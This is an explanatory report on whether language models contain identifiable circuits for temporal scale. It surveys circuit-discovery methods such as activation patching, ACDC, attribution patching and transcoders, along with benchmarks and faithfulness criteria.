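# Whether language models contain identifiable circuits for abstract properties such as temporal scale

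## What a circuit is and what it would mean for time scale to have one

A circuit is a small set of a neural network's parts, together with the connections between them, that carries out an identifiable computation and accounts for some of the network's behaviour. Researchers have described circuits in language models for narrow tasks, such as picking the right name to finish a sentence. It is less clear whether models also contain circuits for abstract properties such as temporal scale, the length of time that a situation, plan or event spans, from seconds to centuries. A reader knows that "I will eat lunch now" concerns the next hour and "I will plan for retirement" concerns the coming decades, although the sentence about retirement mentions no length of time. Language models can often tell such sentences apart too, and some researchers suspect that they do this with a small, separable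 circuit.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the output is a score, or logit, for every token that could come next. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the steps in between in terms that circuit researchers still use. The model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. This vector starts the residual stream at that token's position. Each layer reads the stream, computes something from it and adds the result back, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the original token vector and everything earlier layers have added. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into logits.

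A layer has two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between positions. The output of one head at position *i* is

$$h(x)_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij} W_V x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the residual stream at position *j* and $A_{ij}$ is the weight that the head gives to position *j*. The matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ fix what the head picks up and how it writes the result. The heads of a layer work in parallel and their outputs simply add up. After them comes the MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron"), which works on one position at a time and passes the vector through a large bank of simple units, the neurons. Elhage and colleagues mostly left MLP layers out. They studied models of at most two layers with attention heads only, and called their lack of progress on MLP layers a major weakness. The gap matters for abstract properties, because later searches often find MLP layers among the most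 important components.

Since every component adds to the same stream, any component can affect any later one. Researchers therefore draw the model as a graph, with components as nodes and an edge wherever one node's output can contribute to another's input. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that is a standard subject of circuit research, has 144 heads and 12 MLP layers. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) counts 1,188 heads and MLP layers in Qwen3-4B, a newer model from Alibaba. When single MLP neurons are the nodes, the models in that study have between 229,376 and 350,208 nodes. A circuit is a small subgraph that has been shown to carry out a computation.

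### Features, probes and steering

The idea of circuits came from image recognition. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. They proposed that such networks consist of features, which are directions in the space of a layer's activations (the numbers its neurons output for a given input), and that weighted connections join the features into circuits. Their main example was a family of neurons that respond to curves, each to a different orientation. They gave seven arguments that these neurons detect curves, three of which rest on the circuit: the incoming weights can be read as a curve-detecting algorithm, the later features that draw on the neurons include circles and spirals, and when the researchers set all the weights by hand according to their understanding, the result behaved much like the original. They called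 their general claims speculative. They also reported neurons that respond to several unrelated things, including one that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, which is one reason to define a feature as a direction rather than a single neuron.

Researchers often use a sparse autoencoder to look for features in a language model. This second network rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few units from a large dictionary. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of these units, lists one from layer 8 of GPT-2 small under the label "dates and time periods" and another from the attention output of layer 5 under "temporal references regarding duration and timelines". Language models wrote both labels, so the labels are hypotheses about what the units represent.

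A probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations. They might collect activations on sentences with short-term and long-term content, train the probe on most of them and check whether it sorts the rest correctly. In steering, researchers add a vector to the activations while the model runs and check whether the output shifts. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* uses probes to find a short-term versus long-term direction in Qwen3-32B and shows that adding this direction moves the model's choices towards sooner or later options.

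### Four things called time

Research on "time" in language models covers several subjects. One is the date of a fact, which *Does Time Have Its Place?* (2025) tests with prompts such as "In 1999, [X] was a member of sports team", where the model has to recall something that was true in a given year. Another is order. In *Mechanistically interpreting time in GPT-2 small*, Gould, Ho and colleagues studied how the model continues "If today is Monday, tomorrow is", which requires the next item from a memorised list. A third is the duration between two dates, which *When and How Long?* (2026) studies and which requires the model to do calendar arithmetic.

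A plan's time horizon is another separate concept. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the future moment at which an agent assesses outcomes against an objective. The paper distinguishes this from temporal preference, which is how much an agent values an outcome depending on when it arrives. For example, an investor may understand that a fund pays out in ten years and still want the money now.

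Temporal scale, as in the lunch and retirement sentences, is closest to horizon. It often has to come from knowledge about the activity, because the text contains no date or number. *Time in the Residual Stream* (Gupta and Shenk, 2026) describes horizon as a continuous magnitude that no single token carries, and notes that earlier work on temporal representations looked at the distance between calendar years. A model could have a clear circuit for getting from Monday to Tuesday and no comparable circuit for distinguishing an afternoon from a decade, so evidence about weekdays or years bears on temporal scale only by analogy. Similarly, the Neuronpedia unit for "dates and time periods" responds to dates, judging by its label, but may not respond to how long anything takes.

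### Readable, located, computed by a circuit

Three claims about a property such as temporal scale are easy to run together, and each needs more evidence than the one before.

The weakest claim is that the property can be read from the activations. A probe that accurately sorts new sentences is good evidence for this, but poor evidence that the model uses what the probe reads. In *When and How Long?*, a probe recovered the day of the year from a layer's activations, yet removing the direction it relied on had no effect on the model's answers about durations. Removing a different, four-dimensional part of the same layer's activations made performance collapse. A probe can also succeed through a shortcut. *What is temporal awareness?*, the introductory page of an open research project on time in language models, reports that in a code-writing test that seemed to show a model planning ahead,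 the function's name and inputs alone predicted the outcome as well as the model's activations did.

A stronger claim is that the property has a causal location, meaning that certain layers or components affect behaviour that depends on it. Showing this requires an intervention, such as ablating a component (removing its contribution) or patching it (replacing its activation with the one from a different prompt). Rios-Sialer and colleagues make this kind of claim about temporal preference in Qwen3-4B, though they call what they found a subgraph and leave tracing a finer circuit to future work. Steering gives related but looser evidence because it shows that the output responds to a direction, but not which components normally write that direction into the residual stream.

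The strongest claim is that a small circuit with an understood algorithm computes the property. Someone making this claim should be able to explain what each component detects, what it passes on and how later components combine the results, and to predict what a new intervention will do. For temporal scale, certain heads might collect cues such as "retirement", certain MLP layers might turn those cues into a rough magnitude, and later heads might carry the magnitude to the position where the model produces its answer.

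Such an account may not exist. Hundreds of components might each add a little to the same direction in the residual stream. A probe would then work well, steering might too, and patching a whole layer would have a large effect, but there would be no small circuit to find. Gupta and Shenk report that the heads that encoded horizon best were almost never the heads whose removal or replacement changed the output most, which is one reason to take this possibility seriously.

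### From a task to a concept

A search for a circuit normally begins with a task. The researcher needs prompts on which the model behaves in a known way, contrasting prompts on which it behaves differently, and a number that measures the difference, usually one answer's logit minus another's. The result is a circuit for that behaviour on those prompts. Temporal scale is a property involved in many tasks, such as choosing between a payment today and a larger one next year, guessing how long a repair will take, or giving advice that suits a ten-year plan. A circuit for temporal scale would have to be used in all of them.

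Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, looked for a circuit for a comparable concept, the distinction between animate and inanimate things. They gave four models, including GPT-2 small, pairs of unfinished sentences. For example, "The victim was examined by the" should continue with a person, and "The victim was blinded by the" with an inanimate cause. They measured the average logit of 400 to 450 nouns for people minus the average for a similar number of inanimate nouns. They then looked for the smallest set of connections that restored at least 85% of the difference when copied from the run on one sentence into the run on the other. The set they found contained 1.74% of the connections in Qwen 3 4B and between 7% and 13% in the other three models. Random sets of the same size restored almost nothing.

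Punzo and colleagues' result supports a circuit for completing one type of passive sentence, a task that draws on animacy. It is weaker evidence of a circuit for animacy itself, for two reasons. The search used only sentence pairs that a model already handled correctly, about half of the total. The circuits also carried over unevenly to other tasks involving animacy, so Punzo and colleagues warn against treating them as universal animacy circuits.

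Other evidence on whether tasks share circuits is mixed. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) cites several findings that one circuit supports different behaviours, and that multilingual models reuse circuits across languages. But *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested 32 variants of four familiar tasks and found that a circuit from one variant carried over to another in fewer than half of the pairs. If small changes to a single task can require a different circuit, it is a strong hypothesis that one circuit handles everything involving temporal scale.

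Overlap between circuits also needs a baseline. When Li and Subramani used one standard search method to compare circuits for different tasks, pairs of circuits shared an average of 56% of their combined components, even though some of the tasks had little to do with each other. Finding that two temporal tasks share most of their components would therefore be weak evidence of a circuit for time scale, unless a task unrelated to time shared clearly fewer components with them.

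### A plan for GPT-2

The temporal awareness project stated the hypothesis and set targets in advance. Justin Shenk, a co-author of both time-horizon studies named above, hosts the project's code on GitHub. The project's guide for newcomers, *Start here*, defines horizon as how far into the future a decision reaches. The plan for GPT-2 appears in *Temporal Circuits*, an undated web page that rewords one of the project's GitHub issues. The page cites issue 19, on scoring single tokens, and the number and topic match those on the project's page *Can we read a model's sense of time?*

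The plan starts from a probe that detects temporal scope with a reported accuracy of 97.1% at layer 8. (The project's home page, *Can we tell what an AI is thinking about time?*, now gives 92.5% for its small model.) The first phase patches each of the 144 heads, using the lunch and retirement sentences, and records how far the probe's estimate at layer 8 moves. The second looks for sparse autoencoder units that respond differently to short-term and long-term prompts. The third joins the results into a circuit diagram. Success means meeting four targets:

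| Target | Claim it bears on |
|---|---|
| At least three heads with attribution (the effect of patching) above 0.1 | Location, for the probe's reading |
| At least ten clearly interpretable temporal features | Readability |
| Accuracy falls by more than 20% when the circuit is ablated | Location |
| The circuit works in three or more domains, such as finance and health | Generality |

Meeting the plan's target for heads would be weaker evidence than it appears, because the plan measures each head's effect on the probe's estimate, and a head can shift that estimate without changing GPT-2's output. Heads in the last three layers act after the point of measurement, so the plan would miss them even if they strongly affected the model's answer. The two sentences also differ in subject matter, so a head that distinguishes food from finance could be mistaken for one that tracks time scale.

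Ten interpretable features is an easy threshold to meet in a dictionary of 24,576 units, the size of the layer 8 dictionary on Neuronpedia. Units for calendar dates might make up many of the ten without having any connection to horizon.

The ablation target comes closest to testing for a circuit, and the plan lists it under "circuit faithfulness". Faithfulness usually means that the circuit reproduces the behaviour when the rest of the model is ablated, whereas ablating the circuit itself shows only that its components matter. Starting from 97.1%, a fall of 20 points would leave accuracy at about 77%, still far above the 50% expected from guessing between two equally common classes, so much of the relevant machinery could lie outside the circuit. Without a comparison to ablating other tasks' circuits, the fall would also be weak evidence that the circuit is specific to time. Across six tasks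 and five models, Li and Subramani found that ablating a task's own circuit of attention heads and MLP layers reduced accuracy by only 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points more than ablating the circuits of other tasks, depending on the search method.

Success in several domains would help rule out a circuit for financial vocabulary. But the task in every domain is to sort sentences into short-term and long-term, and a circuit for time scale would have to work on other tasks too.

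Meeting all four targets would thus make a good case that temporal scope is readable in GPT-2 and a partial case that it has a location, but no target tests an algorithm. The plan does sketch one, in which two early heads attend to words such as "now" and "future", MLP layers 4 and 5 combine these cues, and layer 8 holds the result. The sketch is a prediction of the answer's form, made before any patching. It doesn't cover the plan's own long-term example, "I will plan for retirement", because that sentence contains no time word for the early heads to attend to.

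## How researchers search for a circuit

Researchers usually look for a circuit by running the model on two prompts, copying part of the computation from one run into the other, and measuring how much the answer changes. The main methods differ in how much they copy at a time and in whether they carry out each copy or only estimate its effect.

### Paired prompts

Researchers compare a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour, with a corrupted prompt, which lacks the relevant cue or calls for a different answer. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Both are English sentences about a landmark's location, so components that track only the language or the topic have similar activations in both runs, and copying those activations from one run to the other changes little. The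 experiment therefore picks out components that track which landmark is named. If the second prompt were an Italian sentence about the Colosseum, the experiment would pick out components that track the language.

A search therefore finds whichever parts of the model handle the difference between the two prompts, which makes time scale hard to isolate. "Patching the tyre will take a few" and "Rebuilding the bridge will take a few" might be a more closely matched pair than the lunch and retirement sentences. The model should continue the first with "minutes" and the second with "years", but even these sentences differ in more than duration. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a software toolkit for circuit research, identifies building well-formed pairs as the bottleneck that has kept most searches to a few standard tasks.

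### Activation patching in two directions

In denoising, the researcher saves the activations from the clean run, then runs the corrupted prompt and overwrites one component's activation with the saved one. If the model now gives the right answer, the clean activation was sufficient to restore it. In noising, the researcher instead copies a corrupted activation into the clean run. If the model no longer gives the right answer, it needed the original activation.

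A normalised score makes results comparable across prompts. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count letters, uses the standard form:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}$$

Suppose the logit difference is 3 on the clean prompt and −1 on the corrupted prompt, and copying in one head's clean activation raises it from −1 to 1.8. The score is (1.8 + 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.7, so that head restored 70% of the gap. A score of 0 means the patch had no effect on the logit difference. The score falls below 0 if the patch lowers the logit difference below its corrupted value, and rises above 1 if the patch raises it past its clean value. In noising, the same formula gives the share of the gap that remains after the patch.

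Denoising and noising can lead to opposite conclusions about the same component. Suppose that either of two heads, A and B, can supply the whole answer. Denoising A alone raises the logit difference from −1 to 3, so A appears fully responsible. Noising A alone leaves the difference at 3 because B still supplies the answer, so A appears irrelevant. The same holds for B, and only noising both heads lowers the difference to −1. If a later component instead requires the output of both heads, denoising either one alone has no effect, while noising either one alone removes the answer.

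Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that the noising effect equals the denoising effect plus an interaction term, which measures how far a component's influence depends on the state of the rest of the model. For head A the noising effect is 0 and the denoising effect is 4, so the interaction is −4. They then ranked all the attention heads in several models by each effect and compared the rankings. In GPT-2 small the rank correlation was 0.996 for a grammar task whose prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural. It was about 0.51 for two tasks with less similar prompts, and on those tasks it fell as low as 0.15 in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 in GPT-2 XL. Prompts that differ in time scale usually differ in much else, so ranking heads by only one of the two effects would be weak evidence of which heads matter.

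Choosing very similar prompts only partly solves the problem. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends corrupting a prompt by swapping a few tokens for similar ones. In the indirect object task, the model must finish "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Swapping the names makes the two rankings agree, but the corrupted sentence still contains a repeated name, so the swap hardly affects the heads that detect repetition. A noising ranking that used this corruption would leave four heads of the published circuit out of the top 26.

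Backup heads cause a similar problem in real models. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) noised two groups of heads in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task: the main group, and the backups that take over when the main group fails. The backups scored 0.74 and the main group 0.14. When the researchers also held later components at their original values, so that nothing could compensate, the main group scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60. However, building this correction fully into a search method lowered the quality of the results in GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B.

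Exact patching requires a new forward pass (one run of the model) for every component on every prompt. GPT-2 small has only 156 attention heads and MLP layers combined, so this takes little compute, but the total grows with the number of components and the compute each run requires.

### Path patching and ACDC

Patching a head changes the input of everything downstream, so the experiment doesn't show how the head affects the answer. The head might write to the output directly, or it might feed a second head that does. Path patching separates these cases by letting the change reach only a chosen receiver.

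*Interpretability in the Wild*, the 2022 paper on the indirect object circuit, describes path patching in an appendix. The researcher first runs the model on both prompts and saves the activations. In a third run, on the original prompt, the researcher gives the sending head its value from the other prompt, freezes every other head at its original value, and records the receiver's resulting value. In a fourth run, the researcher inserts only that recorded value. MLP layers are recomputed in the third run, so effects that pass through them count as part of the path. The first two runs can be reused for every path, but each new combination of sender and receivers needs two more. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) turns the technique into a general formalism for claims about which paths matter.

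Tracing paths by hand is slow. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. It begins with the whole graph and works backwards from the output. At each component, it replaces one incoming edge's activation with the corrupted value and measures how far the model's predictions move, using KL divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two probability distributions. If *G* is the full model and *H* is the subgraph that remains so far, ACDC permanently removes an edge when

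$$D_{KL}(G \,\|\, H_{\text{without edge}}) - D_{KL}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

The researcher sets ACDC's threshold τ, and a higher value leaves a smaller subgraph. On a task where GPT-2 small must complete a war's end year so that it falls after the start year, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

The algorithm tends to miss heads that make the right answer less likely, because removing such a head can improve performance. Its results depend heavily on the threshold, the metric and the corrupted prompts, and in one case on the order in which it tested the edges. The search is also slow on models much larger than GPT-2 small, because every edge needs its own forward pass, as *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) notes.

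### Estimating the effect of a patch

Edge attribution patching, or EAP, replaces the thousands of separate experiments with an estimate. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, score the edge from component *u* to component *v* as

$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_v L$$

Here $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of *u* on the clean and corrupted prompts, and *L* is the quantity of interest, such as the logit difference with its sign reversed. The gradient $\nabla_v L$ is the rate at which *L* changes for very small changes in the input to *v*. The formula assumes that this rate stays constant from the clean value to the corrupted one. For each pair of prompts, two forward passes and one backward pass (which computes gradients) are enough to score every edge in the model.

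EAP's estimates can be poor. On a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found that EAP scores explained only 27% of the variance in the true patching effects, and estimated that the scores overstated those effects by about a factor of two. EAP still recovered the hand-found circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks, which suggests that it can rank edges usefully even when its estimates of their effects are wrong. Syed and colleagues recommend using EAP to discard most edges, then running ACDC on the rest.

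A plain gradient completely misses an activation's effect where the output has levelled off. Suppose an activation is 0 on the corrupted prompt and 2 on the clean one, and the output equals the activation up to 1 and stays at 1 beyond that. Corrupting the activation lowers the output from 1 to 0, but the gradient at the clean value is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of zero.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, address this with EAP-IG, where IG stands for integrated gradients. The method blends the two prompts' token embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer) in several proportions and averages the gradient over the blends:

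$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\right)$$

The clean and corrupted embeddings are *x* and *x′*, and *m* is the number of steps. In the example, if the activation rises evenly, its values at the five steps are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The gradient is 1 at the first two points and 0 at the other three, so it averages 0.4. Multiplying this average by the change of 2 gives an estimated drop of 0.8, close to the true drop of 1.

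Five steps were enough in practice, and took roughly five times as much compute as EAP. Hanna and colleagues tested EAP-IG on six tasks in GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 edges by their count, and found that its subgraphs reproduced the model's behaviour at least as well as EAP's. Exact patching sometimes did better than both. EAP-IG's scores can also vary with the sample of prompts, and some edges' scores change sign, so whether a particular edge appears to belong to a circuit may depend on the prompts used.

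### From heads to features

A subgraph of heads and MLP layers can be accurate and still hard to interpret, because a single component may do several unrelated things. A researcher who learns that MLP layer 5 matters for time scale still doesn't know what it computes. Many researchers have therefore moved from components to features. Sparse autoencoders supply features for the activations at one point in the model, but they don't describe how an MLP layer turns its input into its output. To describe that step, researchers use a transcoder, a second network that learns to reproduce the layer's output from its input using only a few active features at a time.

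*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses cross-layer transcoders, whose features read from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones. The researchers replace the model's MLP layers with the transcoder and call the result a replacement model. They then draw an attribution graph for a given prompt. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features and the possible output tokens, and its edges show how much each node directly contributes to another. Unlike patching, the method needs no corrupted prompt, but it requires training a transcoder for each model beforehand, which takes most of the computation.

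A transcoder never reproduces the MLP layers perfectly, so the graph includes error nodes to represent whatever its features miss. If much of the influence on an answer runs through error nodes, the graph leaves that part of the computation unexplained.

As the other simplification, the researchers fix each head's attention pattern, and the scaling factors that normalise the residual stream, at the values they had on the prompt. The blogger rakaar explains in *Paper of the Day* that this makes every interaction between features linear, so their contributions add up. But the graph can then show only what a head moved between positions, not why the head attended where it did. If a model identified time scale by attending to "retirement" rather than "plan", that choice would be missing from the graph. Knowledge Atlas, a website of notes on research papers, lists this limitation and adds that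 only about 25% of prompts give a satisfying insight.

Researchers also need to check graphs against the original model. *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library that Anthropic released in May 2025, draws graphs for models with trained transcoders. According to its PyPI page, a user can also set a feature to any value and observe how the output changes. Such an intervention provides much better evidence that the model uses a feature than the graph alone.

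### Training models to have small circuits

OpenAI researchers changed the model instead of the search method. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), they trained transformers in which most weights are exactly zero, so that each component connects to few others. They then pruned the models to the parts needed for each task. On average across the tasks, the resulting circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict text about equally well. Ablating these circuits severely damaged performance.

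The follow-up study *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial share of the remaining weights could be explained one at a time, which was not true of ordinary models.

These results show that a language model can perform simple tasks with small, readable circuits if training forces it to. They are weak evidence about GPT-2 or Qwen3, which were not trained this way. OpenAI's researchers also trained bridges, linear maps that translate between the activations of a sparse model and those of an existing ordinary one. A bridge could in principle link a readable circuit for time scale in a sparse model to the corresponding activations in an ordinary model.

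### How the methods compare

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Aaron Mueller and colleagues introduced in 2025, gives circuit-finding methods a common test. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark and reports a competition based on it. Methods search for the circuits that four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B, use to identify indirect objects, do two-digit arithmetic, and answer multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects and school science questions. None of these tasks was designed to test time scale or a similarly abstract property, so a method that does well on MIB may do less well on such properties.

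For each method, MIB builds subgraphs of increasing size, ablates everything else and measures how much of the logit difference remains. A value of 1 matches the full model. The benchmark then summarises the curve in two ways. CPR is the area under it, so higher is better. CMD is the area between the curve and 1, so 0 is best. Arad and colleagues report these CPR scores:

| Method | Indirect objects, GPT-2 small | Indirect objects, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 |
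|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of edges | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 |
| EAP | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| EAP-IG | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
| Average of four methods | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 |

EAP-IG beat plain EAP in all three columns, and in Qwen-2.5 it also beat the exact patching that it approximates. This can happen because scoring edges one at a time misses interactions between them, even when the scores are exact. The last row comes from a competition entry that combined three versions of EAP with a method that learns which edges to prune. Another entry discarded edges whose scores changed sign between samples of the data, and scored especially well on CMD.

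A CPR well above 1 means the subgraphs favour the right answer more strongly than the full model does, usually because they leave out components that make that answer less likely. CPR is useful for finding what helps a model perform a task, but it is a poor measure of whether a subgraph explains what the model does.

The distinction matters for the method that now leads the benchmark, which Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) describe in *Matryoshka attribution*. The method trains a score for every component. At each training step, it picks a random number *k*, mostly preserves the *k* highest-scoring components, pushes the rest towards their corrupted values and adjusts the scores to protect the right answer. It averaged 5.6 on MIB's CPR leaderboard, against 1.95 for the runner-up. Arora and colleagues point out that CPR has no upper limit and gives most of its weight to large subgraphs,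 so even a random ordering scores about 0.25. They also released an extended benchmark, MIB+, which covers single neurons and sparse autoencoder features and adds tasks on grammar and arithmetic.

*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues) attributes most of this CPR lead to overshoot. Its method, JuntaLearner, learns which heads matter by patching sets of them together, starting with large sets and shrinking them. Summed over MIB's twelve combinations of model and task, 1 − CMD was 9.1 for JuntaLearner and 1.0 for Matryoshka attribution, out of a possible 12. Matryoshka attribution recovered the behaviour with smaller subgraphs, however, so the better choice depends on whether a researcher wants the smallest working subgraph or the closest match to the model.

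JuntaLearner has a modest advantage over patching each head (exact patching). Across fifteen other combinations of model and task, with one setting per model, JuntaLearner averaged 0.65 and exact patching 0.64 on a measure of how much damage removing the top heads does. JuntaLearner's clearest gain is speed on large models. On the slowest task with Llama-3.1-8B, it took 14 to 16 minutes, while exact patching took 97.

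In the same experiments, for three of five tasks in Qwen3-1.7B, removing the heads that EAP-IG scored highest for a task did more damage to the other tasks, on average, than to that task. If EAP-IG were used on a time-scale task, many of the heads it found might therefore be general-purpose heads that the model needs for almost anything.

MIB's circuit track tests only whether a method finds the right parts. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) introduces what it calls the first benchmark for AI agents that explain what the parts of a circuit do, a step researchers still mostly do by hand.

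## The tests a proposed circuit has to pass

A search method returns a subgraph whether or not the model has a small circuit for the behaviour. Researchers therefore test the subgraph separately, usually by ablating some components and measuring how well the rest perform the task. *Interpretability in the Wild*, the paper by Kevin Wang and colleagues on the indirect object circuit, sets out the standard criteria of faithfulness, completeness and minimality.

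### Three criteria on a toy circuit

Let *M* be the full model and *C* the proposed circuit. *F*(*C*) is the average logit difference when researchers ablate everything outside *C*. The symbol ∖ means "without", so *M* ∖ *K* is the model with the components in *K* ablated.

A circuit is faithful if it performs about as well as the model, so that this gap is small:

$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

It is complete if the circuit and the model also respond alike to damage. For every subset *K* of the circuit, this gap should be small:

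$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

It is minimal if every component *v* makes a difference in at least some condition. For each *v*, there should be a set *K* of other circuit components for which this change is large:

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

Suppose only three components of a model affect its answer. A reader R detects a cue, and a writer W turns the cue into an answer. A backup B performs the same function as W slightly less well, but only when W is missing. Both W and B depend on R.

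| Components still working | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| R, W and B | 4 |
| R and W | 4 |
| R and B | 3 |
| R alone, or any set without R | 0 |

The proposed circuit {R, W} is perfectly faithful, since |4 − 4| = 0. To test completeness, the researcher ablates W in both the circuit and the model. The circuit's logit difference falls to 0, but the model's falls only to 3 because it still has B. The gap of 3 shows that the circuit lacks something the model can use.

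Adding B makes the circuit complete. B also passes the minimality test, but only if the researcher chooses a *K* that includes W. Removing B changes nothing while W is working, but it lowers the logit difference from 3 to 0 once W has been ablated. An idle component would fail the test because removing it would make no difference under any choice of *K*.

Completeness is hard to check because a circuit of 26 components has about 67 million subsets, and researchers can only test a sample. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets, groups of heads with the same role, and subsets built one component at a time to maximize the gap between the circuit and the full model. Their circuit did well on the random and grouped subsets but badly on some of the others, so a circuit that passes a limited search may still be incomplete.

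Some later studies use a simpler version. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) rescales faithfulness so that 1 is perfect:

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{F(C) - F(\varnothing)}{F(M) - F(\varnothing)}$$

The study tests completeness by ablating the circuit and checking whether performance falls to *F*(∅), the result with everything ablated. *Explaining the Explainer* (van Breda and Acar, 2026) uses a similar test on a transformer that writes equations to fit data. In the toy model, this version of the test would miss the backup, B. Ablating R and W leaves only B, which can't work without R, so the logit difference falls to 0 and the incomplete circuit {R, W} passes.

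*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to find backups that takes less computation. The method ablates each component in the intact model and again after the main components are removed, then ranks components by how much the effect grows. For B, the effect grows from 0 to 3. The paper also proves that a completely dormant backup can give the same results as an irrelevant component in every measurement of single components in the intact model. On the indirect object task, the method ranked a known backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When other sets of three heads that did similar damage were removed, the figure fell to about 40%, so the result depended on which heads were missing and not simply on the model being weaker.

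Minimality tests can mislead too. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a circuit in which one component supplies the right answer and two others add irrelevant signals that cancel out. All three components appear necessary, because removing either of the two leaves the other's signal uncancelled and ruins the answer, but removing both does not affect the answer. Hadad and colleagues call such a circuit locally minimal, and reserve the term subset-minimal for a circuit from which no group of components can be removed without ruining the answer.

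A component can also pass the minimality test by supplying something that almost any task requires. Li and Subramani found 17 components that belonged to the circuits for all six of their tasks in Llama-3.2-3B, so finding these components in a circuit for time scale would explain little. Fourteen were MLP layers and three were attention heads, one of which attended 7.9 times as much to the marker at the start of the text as to the rest of the prompt.

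Even a component that is specific to the task may not represent the property. In "I will plan for retirement", a head might copy the word "retirement" to the end of the sentence, where later components infer a time scale of decades. Ablating the head would ruin the answer, even though the head carries only the word. The three criteria cannot distinguish this head from one that represents time scale, because they measure only how well the model performs. A probe may not distinguish them either. Van Breda and Acar probed components that they had already shown to matter, and concluded that the probes mainly captured correlations.

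### How the ablation method changes the score

Faithfulness also depends on what replaces the ablated activations. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that researchers make:

- the size of the parts, such as heads or neurons
- whether to ablate components, edges or whole paths
- the replacement value, such as zero, an average or a value from another prompt
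- which token positions to ablate
- the direction of the patch, noising or denoising
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices.

The indirect object circuit originally recovered 87% of the model's logit difference. When Miller and colleagues varied the ablation method, scores ranged from below 0% to above 100%. The score rose substantially when they ablated edges instead of components, and fell when they ablated every token position instead of only those outside the circuit's specification.

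The score even depended on whether the averaging came before or after the division. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 2 and 1.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 1.75 / 2.5, or 70%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt gives 50% and 150%, which average to 100%. In the real data, a few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore have a good average score and still fail on many individual prompts.

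A circuit's score can depend on which values replace the activations outside it. Miller and colleagues tested a circuit that Pythia-2.8B uses to recall which of three sports an athlete plays, a task where guessing would score 33%. The circuit scored 0% when the replacement values came from a prompt about another athlete, who always played a different sport, because those values added evidence for a wrong answer. It scored much higher when the replacement values were averages. The researchers who found the circuit had only wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact, so the 0% does not refute their claim.

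Different ablation methods can also define different circuits. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer made with Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into model weights, so that researchers know the true algorithm. One edge carried only the positions of the tokens. Setting it to zero destroyed that information, but replacing it with its value from another prompt changed nothing, because the positions were the same in both prompts. The edge therefore belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not under replacement. They conclude that the choice of ablation partly determines the task.

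Replacing an activation with its average over many sentences about durations removes information about which duration a sentence implies, but keeps the information that the sentence concerns a duration. Zero ablation removes both. Two researchers using these different methods could therefore find different circuits for time scale, because they would be testing for different things.

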